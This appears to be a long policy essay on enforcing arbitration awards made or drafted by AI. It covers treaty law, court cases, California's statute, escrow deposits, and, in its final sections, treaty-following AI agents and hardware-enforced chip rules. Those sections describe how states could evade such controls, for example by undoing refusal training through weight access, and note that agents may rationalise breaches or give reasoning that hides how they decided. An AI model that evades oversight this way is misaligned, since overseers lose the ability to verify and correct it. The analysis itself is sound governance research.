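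*Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards* is more pessimistic. It argues that rules requiring human arbitrators, the need for reasoned awards and the risk of biased algorithms are significant obstacles. The need for reasons seems a weak objection where the parties are allowed to do without them. Horton (2024) observes in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that American awards are often unreasoned or even unwritten. Nappert doubted that an arbitrator's bias is in itself a ground for refusing enforcement under the Convention. But a judge could still treat serious unfairness as a breach of public policy.

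The EU's AI Act adds another difficulty. It classifies AI used to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular dispute, as "high-risk", including in arbitration. The Act does not ban such systems, but it imposes duties such as human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. Ortolani thinks mandatory rules may still prevent parties from leaving the whole decision to a machine. He also warns that a tribunal using a general-purpose language model might take on the legal duties of the system's provider. He considers it an open question whether a grave breach would justify refusing enforcement.

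Courts usually read the public-policy exception narrowly, which helps an AI-made award between two informed companies. Such an award would have a reasonable chance of being enforced if the seat allowed AI-made awards and the enforcing court had no firm rule against them, but no lawyer could guarantee it. Ortolani sees little appetite for amending the Convention to settle the matter. Ratification would take years, and meanwhile some countries would follow the new text and others the old.

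### ICSID's stricter requirements

The ICSID Convention was evidently written with human arbitrators in mind and leaves almost no room for an AI. Article 14 requires arbitrators on ICSID's official list to be "persons of high moral character" who can exercise independent judgment, and Article 40 requires the same qualities of arbitrators from outside the list. Article 48 requires the members who voted for an award to sign it, and Article 56 covers what happens if an arbitrator dies or resigns.

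A state that lost a case before an AI arbitrator could ask an ICSID committee to annul the award because the tribunal was not properly constituted. Member states could change the ICSID Convention, but every one of them would have to ratify the amendment, so a single government could block it.

The ICSID Convention does not forbid human arbitrators from using AI to draft. If they signed an award drafted this way, the losing state could complain to an annulment committee that the arbitrators had seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure or failed to state their reasons. But if the committee rejected the complaint, national courts could not reopen the matter on public-policy grounds. An AI-drafted award could therefore be safer under the ICSID Convention than under the New York Convention, even though an AI-made award would be much less safe.

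### Two arbitrators accused of relying on AI

John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration in January 2025 against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* says the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and about wanting to finish before a trip.

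The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025) reproduces the main arguments. According to the award, the game platform Roblox had succeeded with "horror elements", a claim LaPaglia considered false and absent from the evidence. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether an AI wrote the passage, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested one had. Valve replied that this was no real evidence. It added that another arbitrator had sanctioned LaPaglia's former lawyer for citing cases an AI had invented, and that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it.

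On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without deciding who was right. LaPaglia had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake, so the court lacked jurisdiction to hear the case. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that a petition to cancel an award needs its own basis for federal jurisdiction, which the federal arbitration statute does not supply. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later ruling. Many of the disputes that companies would first give to an AI are also small, so state courts may decide much of the American law on the subject.

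A Canadian court did reach the issue in April 2026, when Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. An accommodation provider had claimed that a public health authority owed it about C$1.2 million, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day contractual deadline. Mayer Brown reports that every court decision and scholarly article cited in the award was fictitious. The court found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority, and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

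Jeanniot told a trade publication that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and trusted the results without checking them. If so, a human decided the case and the AI only supplied citations. The court still annulled the award because the invented sources were central to the award's reasoning. It compared AI to a law clerk, who may help the arbitrator but not replace him. It also said that minor use of AI, or an isolated false citation, would not always justify annulment.

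The same mistake might not defeat an award elsewhere. English courts generally overturn an award for an irregularity only if it caused substantial injustice, so the award might survive if the deadline would have barred the claim anyway. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in the United States.

The false citations in Quebec also made the AI's involvement unusually easy to detect. An arbitrator who let a reliable model decide the whole case and then checked every citation might leave no trace, and Law360 asked how anyone could tell. As models improve, losing parties may find it harder to prove that an arbitrator delegated too much, even if more arbitrators do so. In a 2025 survey by Queen Mary and White & Case, cited by Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 91% of practitioners expected to use AI for legal research, though most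 were reluctant to let it draft awards.

### AI arbitrators in standard-form contracts

Consumers opening an account and workers starting a job often accept arbitration by signing terms they cannot negotiate. Horton cites one study that found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies, and another that estimated they covered 60 million non-union American workers. He expects companies to try AI arbitrators in these disputes because the cases are often simple and the savings large. Since 2019, lawyers for consumers and workers have filed thousands of claims at once. These filings can cost a company millions of dollars in arbitration fees, and an AI arbitrator could decide the claims for far less.

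Horton argues that the Federal Arbitration Act, the American statute that makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, should not force people into AI arbitration. The act dates from 1925, when "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. In his reading, it doesn't require courts to enforce an agreement to let a machine decide, so each state can permit, regulate or forbid the practice. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, described to Bloomberg Government the opposite argument, that the act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and some parties' terms may call for an AI.

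Horton's approach seems sensible because consent means less when one side writes the contract. A company could run thousands of its old disputes through several AI arbitrators and choose the one that ruled for it most often. A customer who brings one claim in a lifetime has no comparable information. Two companies negotiating a large contract can each test the systems and bargain over which to use.

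### California's 2026 statute

California has restricted how arbitrators may use AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and, like most California bills, it should take effect the following 1 January. The bill forbids arbitrators to "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). It also forbids them to rely on AI-generated information outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting the parties comment.

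Reed Smith, a law firm, concluded that earlier drafts of the bill would make the American Arbitration Association's system unavailable in cases based in California, and Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said they would make it "virtually unusable". The association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the version before the committee in July also included a sentence barring arbitrators from delegating to AI any task that could influence a decision. The final text omits that sentence.

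It is unclear whether the association's system breaks the new law. The association can say that a human decides every issue and signs every award. An opponent can reply that the law covers "any part" of the decision-making, which must include analysing each issue and proposing the outcome, as the AI does. The section sets no consequence for an award that breaches it, so a loser would still have to persuade a court that the breach justified cancelling the award.

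Horton warned that federal law might override a blanket state ban on AI in arbitration. On his reading of the 1925 act, however, federal law would protect an arbitration only if it had a human arbitrator, so a state could still ban awards made by an AI alone. The association could therefore use federal law to challenge California's rule, which might, oddly, be most vulnerable when applied to the human-supervised system. The rule's wording also addresses an arbitrator who delegates, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a contract that appoints no human arbitrator.

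The other bills Newsom signed that day suggest that California's courts would be cautious about filling this gap in favour of AI arbitrators. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says that one of them stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

### What a human signature cures

A human's signature on the award answers the objection that no arbitrator made it, and can satisfy a national law that requires a human arbitrator. It also identifies someone who must disclose conflicts of interest and whom a party can challenge. But a signature does not fix an award that relies on an argument the parties never had a chance to answer, or one where the person who signed did not decide the case.

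Ast argues that a signature implies the arbitrator thought about the award, so one who signs an AI's draft without judging the merits has misled the parties, just as if an intern had decided the case. Ortolani compares the AI to a tribunal secretary, an assistant who may help arbitrators write. Countries disagree about how much a secretary may do, and Ortolani thinks a loser would need very strong grounds to block enforcement. What the arbitrators did when they "reviewed" the draft matters most. Mondaq reports that the court in the Quebec case found that the arbitrator had abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

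A practical test of human review is whether the reviewer could have reached a different result. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time to read it and permission to reject the AI's draft. Someone who signs ten minutes after receiving a 600-page file has not meaningfully reviewed it. But an arbitrator who reads the file, questions the damages and then agrees with the AI has, even if the draft stays the same.

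The parties might instead instruct a human to sign whatever the AI decides. Ortolani compares this to a consent award, in which an arbitrator turns the parties' settlement into an award, though here the parties have not agreed on the content. Nobody has deceived the parties, so Ast's objection does not apply. But a court that cares who made the decision could reasonably treat the result as an award made by an AI.

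Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. The record could help prove that they reviewed the AI's suggestions adequately, by showing that they rejected some and checked others. But it could also help the losing party show that the arbitrators accepted every suggestion, and it might reveal private deliberations that some countries' laws protect.

### Two tracks and a safer contract

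*The Algorithmic Arbitrator* (2026) proposes separate rules for awards made with AI assistance and awards made by a certified AI system alone. When AI assists, it may retrieve documents, translate and draft, but human arbitrators find the facts, reason about the law and take full responsibility for the award. The article recommends letting AI decide alone only in small pilot schemes for highly structured, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers, and only with explicit consent and a human who can check that the process was lawful and fair.

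The arithmetic supports this limit. Suppose an AI-only process saves the winner $35,000 in fees, but doubts about enforcement reduce the chance of collecting from 95% to 60%. On a $50,000 claim, the winner loses $17,500 in expected payment, which is less than the fees saved. On a $5 million claim, the expected loss is $1.75 million. With these figures, the AI-only process is worth using for claims below $100,000. That limit would rise as courts enforced such awards and the doubts shrank.

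A loser can use doubt about enforcement to settle for less, even if a court would eventually enforce the award. If the loser owes 100 and each side would spend 5 on a court fight, a 95% chance of enforcement puts a settlement between 90 and 100, while a 60% chance puts it between 55 and 65.

The parties can remove some of this uncertainty when they write their contract. It should say whether a human or an AI will decide, and each party should agree to that specifically, not just through an institution's general rules. Akin advises checking the laws of the countries where a winner might need to enforce the award. The parties should also choose a seat whose law permits the process they want.

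If an AI will decide, the contract needs to identify the system and how the parties will lock its version. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator* proposes a dossier for each case that records the tool and version, exceptions to the normal process and the limits of any explanation. Sealed logs and digital fingerprints of the files would reveal later tampering, but not whether the decision was right or the log was complete. The article also warns about hidden instructions in a party's documents and corrupted sources in the system's database.

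Freezing a model version is difficult because a contract can outlast a model by many years. Mayer Brown recommends agreeing on the use of AI at the start of each dispute because the technology changes quickly. But a party that expects to lose may then refuse every version. The contract could prevent this by specifying the last version that a named institution certified before the dispute began, and a human arbitrator if that version no longer runs.

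The parties should require disclosure of the tools, instructions and human checks used in the case. Ast would also run several independent models and require them to agree, much as a three-member tribunal guards against one arbitrator's bias. That would help less if the models make the same mistakes. For a dispute worth millions, it is safer today to let the AI research and draft, show both sides its proposed reasoning, and give a named human enough time and authority to decide against it.

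## Money and control handed over before the ruling

A self-executing remedy works without a court or the loser's cooperation, because a third party already holds whatever the loser would owe. Before the case begins, the parties hand over money, or control of the thing in dispute, and tell the third party to release it as the arbitrator directs. They can agree to this more easily then because neither knows who will lose.

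Four existing arrangements work roughly like this.

| Arrangement | What the third party holds | What triggers release | What the loser can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Iranian money in a Dutch bank | An award against Iran | Decline to refill the account |
| Domain-name disputes | Control of an entry in a register | A panel's decision | Sue within ten business days |
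| EU fines on Poland | EU payments due to Poland | An unpaid fine | Ask the EU's courts to annul the deduction |
| Kleros | Digital money locked in a program | A vote by online jurors | Pay for an appeal |

### How large a deposit has to be

If the deposit covers everything the loser owes, the holder pays the winner from it. But the holder can't carry out an order to close a laboratory. For an order like that, the deposit serves as a bond, which the loser forfeits by defying the ruling. The loser can still defy it, and the compliance condition determines how large the bond must be to prevent this. Suppose a party gains 30 by defying the ruling but loses continued cooperation worth 20. Without a bond, defiance leaves it 10 better off, so the bond must exceed 10.

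The bond must be larger if the loser doubts that it will lose the money. If the loser sees only an 80% chance that the holder will hand the bond over, the bond must exceed 12.5. The bond must also be larger if the loser expects the other side to forgive it soon. If the loser expects that defiance means it loses only 5 of the 20 in cooperation, the bond must exceed 25.

Either party could lose, so both usually have to deposit money. A party that could have earned 4% a year elsewhere gives up about 2.6 by locking up 12 for five years, unless the deposit earns interest. Both also have to choose the amount before they know how much they could gain from defying the ruling. If that gain rises from 30 to 50 during the case, a deposit of 12 is no longer enough. A treaty could require the parties to add more, but a government considering defiance would then have to pay voluntarily, which is the problem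 the deposit was supposed to solve.

### Iran's security account

In November 1979 Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran, and the United States froze billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran freed the hostages, the United States gave up the frozen assets, and the two governments created a tribunal in The Hague to hear claims, such as those from American companies over unpaid contracts and seized property. The frozen assets had been the American claimants' best hope of payment, so the Accords set some of the money aside to pay them.

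The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how the security account worked. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. *Examination of the Mechanism Governing the Recognition and Enforcement of Awards* (Bababeig and Abbasi, 2024) explains that after an award, Algeria's central bank instructed the Dutch bank to pay the winner. Iran had good reason to accept this, because the $1 billion was money it couldn't reach anyway and was about a tenth of the roughly $10 billion that the United States transferred under the deal, although part of the remainder went to repay bank loans.

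In 2016 John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that the tribunal had resolved all of the about 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, and that Americans had received more than $2.5 billion in awards (Daily Sabah, 2016). The account opened with only $1 billion, so much of the money must have come from interest and Iran's later deposits. Iran told the tribunal that every award had been paid from the account immediately and in full. Few investors with awards against other governments have been paid so reliably.

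Iran was less reliable when it had to act itself. It refilled the account for many years, helped by a ruling that let it use the account's interest. But on 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped topping it up. Iran argued that the remaining money was enough, because the last two private claims came to no more than $62 million before interest. In December 2000 the tribunal rejected this argument because the Accords required $500 million regardless of the claims remaining. But it refused to order Iran to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply.

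Iran still didn't refill the account. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges formally asked it to, but said they had no power to enforce their decisions and had now done all they could. They also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until it refilled the account. Bababeig and Abbasi write that Iran took steps to restore the balance in 2005, more than 12 years after it had fallen short. The delay shows that a duty to refill a deposit is no more secure than any other promise. It doesn't prove that Iran would have defied the awards themselves, because by then the missing money had little practical importance.

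### Claims the account did not cover

Some Americans had to rely on a smaller, fixed fund that nobody had a duty to top up. In 1990 the two governments settled 3,066 claims of less than $250,000 each for a lump sum, and an American commission decided who should receive a share. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, 1,066 claimants won awards. They received their full principal of $41.6 million but only 35% of the interest they were owed. The fund could not cover the rest because, according to the department's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014), it had grown from $50 million to $57.8 million, while the awards and interest came to more than $86 million.

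The account paid only awards against Iran, so an Iranian party that won had to pursue the American loser in an American court. According to Judge Lumbard's appeal ruling, the tribunal decided that Avco, an American company, owed two Iranian state companies a net $3,513,086, but a court in Connecticut declined to enforce the award. The tribunal later held that the American refusal violated the Accords (Gibson, 2016, *Securing payment of arbitral awards*). In another case, Gould, an American company, owed Iran money and military equipment. A court initially excused it from delivering the equipment because of American export restrictions, according to Bababeig and Abbasi. The parties eventually agreed that Gould would pay the money and store the equipment in a warehouse in the United States.

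The US government has sometimes paid Iran without any such account. In a 2016 settlement, it returned $400 million that had sat in an Iranian trust fund since before the Accords, plus about $1.3 billion in interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sends $1.7 Billion to Iran*. Kerry defended the settlement as protection against a larger award. Iran's state news agency said the United States paid another $43 million under an award in 2023, according to China Daily (2023).

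The hostages got nothing from the account. The Accords barred their claims against Iran, and the hostages waited more than three decades for compensation from an American fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* says Congress started the fund with $1.025 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas had paid for violating sanctions.

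### Domain names

A domain name, such as a company's web address, belongs to whoever a register lists as its owner. The registrar, the company that sold the name, can change that entry. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which covers .com and many other endings, people who register a name agree in advance to let a panel hear complaints from trademark owners. The trademark owner has to show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The panel can cancel or transfer the name but can't award damages.

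After a decision against the registrant, the registrar waits ten business days. If the loser proves within that time that it has sued the trademark owner in an agreed court, the registrar leaves the name where it is until the lawsuit ends. Otherwise it transfers the name to the trademark owner. The loser doesn't have to do anything for the transfer to happen, and the registrar has a strong reason to act, because it could lose its licence to sell names if it ignored the policy.

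This is the busiest of the four systems. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency and the largest provider of panels, handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These figures include disputes under similar policies for national domain endings such as .fr. But GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that decisions under the main policy fell very slightly across all five providers. WIPO counts more than 80,000 cases over 25 years.

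American courts don't treat these decisions as arbitration awards. A federal appeals court held in *Dluhos v. Strasberg* (2003) that the Federal Arbitration Act's strict limits on challenging awards do not apply to them, so a judge can consider the dispute afresh. Registrars carry the decisions out anyway, though the waiting period has helped at least one prominent loser. A WIPO panel awarded barcelona.com to Barcelona's city council in 2000, but the registrant sued in Virginia and won on appeal in 2003.

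Trademark owners occasionally abuse the system to take a domain name they failed to buy. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, reported that panels found such abuse in 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025. The true figure may be higher, since many registrants never answer a complaint, and a panel may then miss the abuse.

The system works smoothly partly because a domain name exists only as an entry in a register. Domain names also cost little, so a professional squatter can accept losing one and register a similar name the next day. In disputes about AI, the closest equivalent is rented computing power, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in much the same way, though a developer that owned its data centre could keep working.

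### EU fines taken from Poland's payments

The European Union can collect fines from its members without holding a deposit, because it regularly owes them money. If a government defies the EU's Court of Justice, the Court can impose a daily fine, and if the government won't pay, the European Commission can subtract the fine from EU funds due to that country.

In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to mine coal at Turów, near the Czech border, after an order to stop. The next month it added €1 million a day because Poland had not suspended a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges. Poland refused to pay either fine, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland challenged the deductions at the EU's General Court and lost both cases. The May 2024 ruling covered about €68 million for the mine, and the February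 2025 ruling covered about €320 million for the chamber.

The Commission got the money, but Poland didn't fully comply with the Court's orders. Poland never stopped mining at Turów. The Czech government withdrew its case in February 2022 in return for €45 million and measures to limit the damage to its water supply. Poland abolished the disciplinary chamber in July 2022, but the Court found that it had still not fully complied, and in April 2023 halved the daily fine instead of ending it.

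In the compliance condition, q was close to 1 because Poland could do little to stop the deductions, but S was too small. The fine over the mine came to about €180 million a year, while closing the mine would have shut down a power station that supplied several percent of Poland's electricity. The Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money until Poland changed its rules for judges. The prospect of receiving that money probably did more than the fines to persuade the government to abolish the chamber.

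### Kleros and escrow in software

A smart contract is a program that moves digital money when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. A buyer who orders a website can lock the payment in a smart contract, which pays the designer if the buyer approves the work. If the two disagree, the program can hold the money until an online arbitrator decides, then pay the winner.

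Lehmann's *The New York Convention's Borderline* describes Kleros as the leading system of this kind. An algorithm picks jurors from people who have staked digital tokens. The jurors receive the evidence electronically and vote without meeting or knowing one another. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee and a share of the stakes lost by the minority. A party can appeal repeatedly, but each round needs about twice as many jurors as the last and costs more.

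Kleros opened in 2018, and its jurors have decided well over a thousand disputes, fewer than WIPO handles in three months. Many of these disputes were about whether an entry belonged on an online list, so they are weak evidence of how the system would handle large commercial claims.

Lehmann objects that this system pays jurors to guess the majority's opinion, not to find the right answer. Suppose two clever jurors think a defendant is innocent, but each expects ordinary jurors to think otherwise. Both will vote "guilty" to protect their stakes, and the defendant will lose even though most of the jury thought he was innocent. Lehmann concludes that such a decision isn't arbitration under the New York Convention. But the Convention matters only if the winner needs a court to enforce the ruling. If the locked money covers the claim, the program will carry out the ruling even if it is wrong.

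UMA, a similar system, had a notable failure in March 2025. People had bet about $7 million on the prediction market Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. UMA's voters decided that it had, although there was no deal. A single holder of UMA's tokens cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to refund the losers.

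Lehmann also notes that many of these systems can't enforce their own decisions. Defendants may be unwilling or unable to lock up their assets, or may lock up too little to cover the award. A buyer will readily deposit a price it expected to pay anyway, but a company that might one day owe damages for a data leak has much less reason to deposit money.

### What parties cannot or will not deposit

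In three of the four arrangements, the holder already controlled the asset. The United States had frozen Iran's money, the registrar ran the register, and the EU had not yet paid Poland. Rich and powerful parties seldom start with their assets under someone else's control, and they may refuse to hand them over. A government that valued an AI project at $100 billion and future cooperation at $20 billion would need to post a bond of more than $80 billion, and it might well prefer to have no treaty.

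Parties also have to trust whoever holds the money. Iran's central bank once kept some of its foreign reserves in New York through Clearstream, a Luxembourg company. Congress passed a law in 2012 to help the families of bombing victims collect that money, and the Supreme Court upheld their claim in 2016 (Fortune, 2016). The money had nothing to do with the tribunal in The Hague, but any state asked to leave a deposit in a rival's banks will remember the case. In July 2026 victims' groups were asking for payment before the United States released any more Iranian funds under a peace deal, according to *Victims of Iranian-sponsored terror asking Trump to demand restitution* (Kaplan, 2026).

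The founders of a new deposit could reduce this danger by keeping the money in a neutral country and making it immune by treaty from all other claims. They could also divide it among several holders, so that no single government could seize it all. In 1981 the two sides had a Dutch bank hold the money and an Algerian bank give the instructions.

Some stakes can't be held in an account, and some, such as a country's security, can't be handed to a third party at all. A state could let peacekeepers occupy a disputed town before the ruling, but they would have to be strong enough to keep out the losing side's army. A developer can deposit an AI model's files, but the deposit does little to secure compliance if the developer has kept a copy.

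Automatic release also makes mistakes harder to correct. A loser ordered to pay by a court can appeal before parting with the money, but if a holder pays the winner at once, the loser has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it. When software holds the money, there may be nobody with the power to fix an error. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code shared by many digital wallets made by Parity, a software company. About $150 million at that day's prices has been stuck in them ever since.

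### How an AI arbitrator could use a deposit

Deposits suit an AI arbitrator better than the other existing ways to secure compliance. A state that defies the World Court risks its reputation only if others respect the ruling, and an investor with an unpaid award needs a judge to recognise it. With a deposit, only the holder has to act on the ruling, and it promised both sides that it would before either had lost. The payment goes ahead even if the loser thinks that a machine has no right to judge a government.

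The holder also doesn't need to know whether an AI's decision counts as an award. Domain name registrars already act on decisions that American courts don't regard as awards. The loser would have to persuade a court to block the payment, whereas under the New York Convention the winner has to persuade a court to order it. That is a considerable advantage while the law on AI arbitrators remains unsettled, which makes automatic remedies like the ones Forethought proposes attractive.

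Parties that distrust the AI will still refuse to make a deposit or will offer too little. The arbitrator therefore has to win their confidence before the case instead of afterwards, which is easier because neither side is angry about losing yet. The holder would also need a way to check that a ruling came from the agreed version of the AI, such as a digital signature, since a forged ruling could otherwise release the money.

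The contract should allow time for an appeal to human arbitrators, and the holder should keep the money until that time ends. The delay usually costs little. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $1 million for 30 days costs the winner about $4,100, which the holder can cover by investing the deposit. Only urgent cases would need faster payment, and the holder could then release part of the money if the winner guaranteed to return it if an appeal succeeded.

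The parties should also cap the amount that an AI can release without human review. Suppose the AI decides 2% of cases wrongly, and a human review costs $5,000 and catches 80% of the errors. On average, review then prevents wrong payments worth 1.6% of the claim, which is more than the review costs if the claim is above about $310,000. Below that amount, the holder could pay automatically unless the loser appealed. The cap should rise if the AI proves more accurate, and fall if reviewers become cheaper or better.

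The holder should limit the total it releases each week as well as the amount it releases in each case. An AI arbitrator can decide thousands of cases in a day, so one flaw in the model, or one stolen signing key, could empty the whole account through many small payments. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and diverted digital money worth about $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for about four weeks, and in that time the people who ran the blockchain agreed to change its records and return the money to the investors.

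## AI agents and chips built to obey a ruling

Two proposals would build compliance into the loser's own machines, whereas a deposit secures compliance because someone else holds it. In one, a government's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would refuse instructions that breach a treaty. In the other, the chips that train and run AI models would check whether their owner is following the rules, or block uses that would break them.

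Either system would add a term to the compliance condition, because a loser that wants to defy a ruling must first bypass its own agents or chips. If doing so reduces its payoff by k, the loser complies when c ≤ qS + δB/(1−δ) + k. Suppose that complying would reduce its payoff by 30, while sanctions and lost cooperation would reduce it by only 20. Then a k of 10 is enough to make the loser comply. But nobody has built either system in full, so k is unknown, and a determined government would work hard to reduce it.

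### What a treaty-following agent does

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) starts from the worry that AI agents loyal to a government would make it easier for that government to break treaties. Today, a government that wants to break a treaty needs officials who will do it, and some of them may refuse, talk to the press or fear prosecution. An agent that serves only its government's interests would do none of these things. It might even break the treaty without being asked, and other governments couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it to.

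A treaty-following agent obeys its government unless an instruction would breach a treaty that the parties have designated. Developers would align it to the text of that treaty, much as AI companies already train models to follow a written constitution or specification. The agent treats the treaty as a limit on which goals it may accept and how it may pursue them, and it doesn't need to respect the law or fear punishment to do so.

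Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent looks for treaty provisions it might breach and works out what they could plausibly mean. If the text is unclear, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then estimates the chance of a breach. If that chance exceeds the legal risk the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

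The permitted risk has to be low because agents act often. Suppose the treaty allows a 5% risk of breach per step, and an agent takes 1,000 steps that each carry a 3% risk. If its estimates are accurate, it will commit about 30 breaches while following its instructions. The treaty would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each step.

By default, the agent would read the treaty as international lawyers do, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider how the parties had applied the treaty since signing it. Evidence of that practice is easy to fake. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. They also describe tests in which leading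 chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how everyone reads a treaty. The parties could reduce this danger by letting agents rely only on authenticated records.

Honest agents could still disagree. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a clause, while a government's lawyer looks for the most favourable defensible reading. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. Two states' agents might therefore act on different readings of the same clause, and each state would accuse the other of cheating.

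### From a ruling to a refusal

The treaty could create a special court or arbitral body with the authority to interpret it and settle such disagreements. This body could rule on real incidents, and on hypothetical ones to give agents guidance before a problem arose. As its decisions accumulated, agents could extend them to new situations.

The paper proposes that this authority be human. The authority is meant partly to stop agents from acting on a bizarre reading of the treaty that they have reasoned their way into. An AI arbitrator would weaken that safeguard, especially if it came from the same family of models as the agents and made the same mistakes. Human judges could restore the safeguard by reviewing each ruling before the agents received it, though the process would lose some of the AI's speed.

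The arbitrator could sign the ruling, and the parties could add it to an authenticated register. Agents would then search the register whenever the disputed clause came up, or their developers would retrain them on the ruling. An agent that had estimated a 4% risk that an activity would be a breach might raise its estimate to 95%, and would then refuse to continue.

The losing state controls most of this chain. It gives the agents their instructions, controls what they can read and installs the next version. It could withhold a ruling from them or replace them with agents that were never given the treaty. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo common kinds of training that make it refuse requests.

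Other states would therefore need to check which agents the losing state was using. They might compare each model's weights with an approved version, or require every agent to connect to a certified server that audited its legal judgements. These checks would be less intrusive than watching everything a government does, but they would have to cover its military and intelligence networks, where governments are least willing to admit inspectors.

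An agent can easily obey an order not to do something, but it can carry out an order to pay money or return a town only if it already controls the money or the soldiers. The treaty should also make each state responsible for what its agents do. Otherwise, as Maas and Olasunkanmi warn, an agent might commit a breach that international law attributes to nobody, and the arbitrator would have no state to rule against.

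In 2025 the paper judged AI agents too brittle and unreliable for this role. They have become much more capable since, but that does not remove the problem. An agent that is better at legal reasoning can also write more convincing excuses, and its overseers may be unable to tell a sound argument from a rationalisation. An agent's written reasoning also does not always show how it reached its conclusion.

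### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The hardware proposal comes from a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor what goes in and out. It can also sign statements about the work the AI chip has done.

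Processors across many chips can combine their statements, so a developer could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the model's design. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements, and might permanently disable the AI chip. The whole design would be open to inspection, so rival states could check it for hidden flaws.

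*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements that use these chips only for verification from agreements that also use them to enforce a set of rules.

| | Verification only | Rules enforced on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| What the chips do | Sign reports about their work | Refuse prohibited work |
| Who responds to a breach | Other states | The chips, unless someone has defeated them |
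| How a state can leave | At once | Slowly, by making other chips, or secretly, by defeating the rules |
| Main danger | A sudden return to racing | One side escapes while the other stays bound |

Enforced rules sound stronger, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable. In their model, two rival blocs each get 1 from keeping the agreement. A bloc that wins an AI race gets W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, defecting pays when

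W(1 − d)w > 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5, complying is worth 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Defecting is then better than complying only if the first defector's chance of winning, w, is more than 74%. Under a verification-only agreement, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the breach, which keeps w close to 50% and makes defecting worth 0.675. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly found a way round them could build up a lead while its rival's chips still enforced them, so w might be much higher.

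This result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 3, defecting at even odds yields 1.35, and the agreement won't be stable at that level of risk however quickly defection is detected.

### Who signs the rules, and what nobody has built

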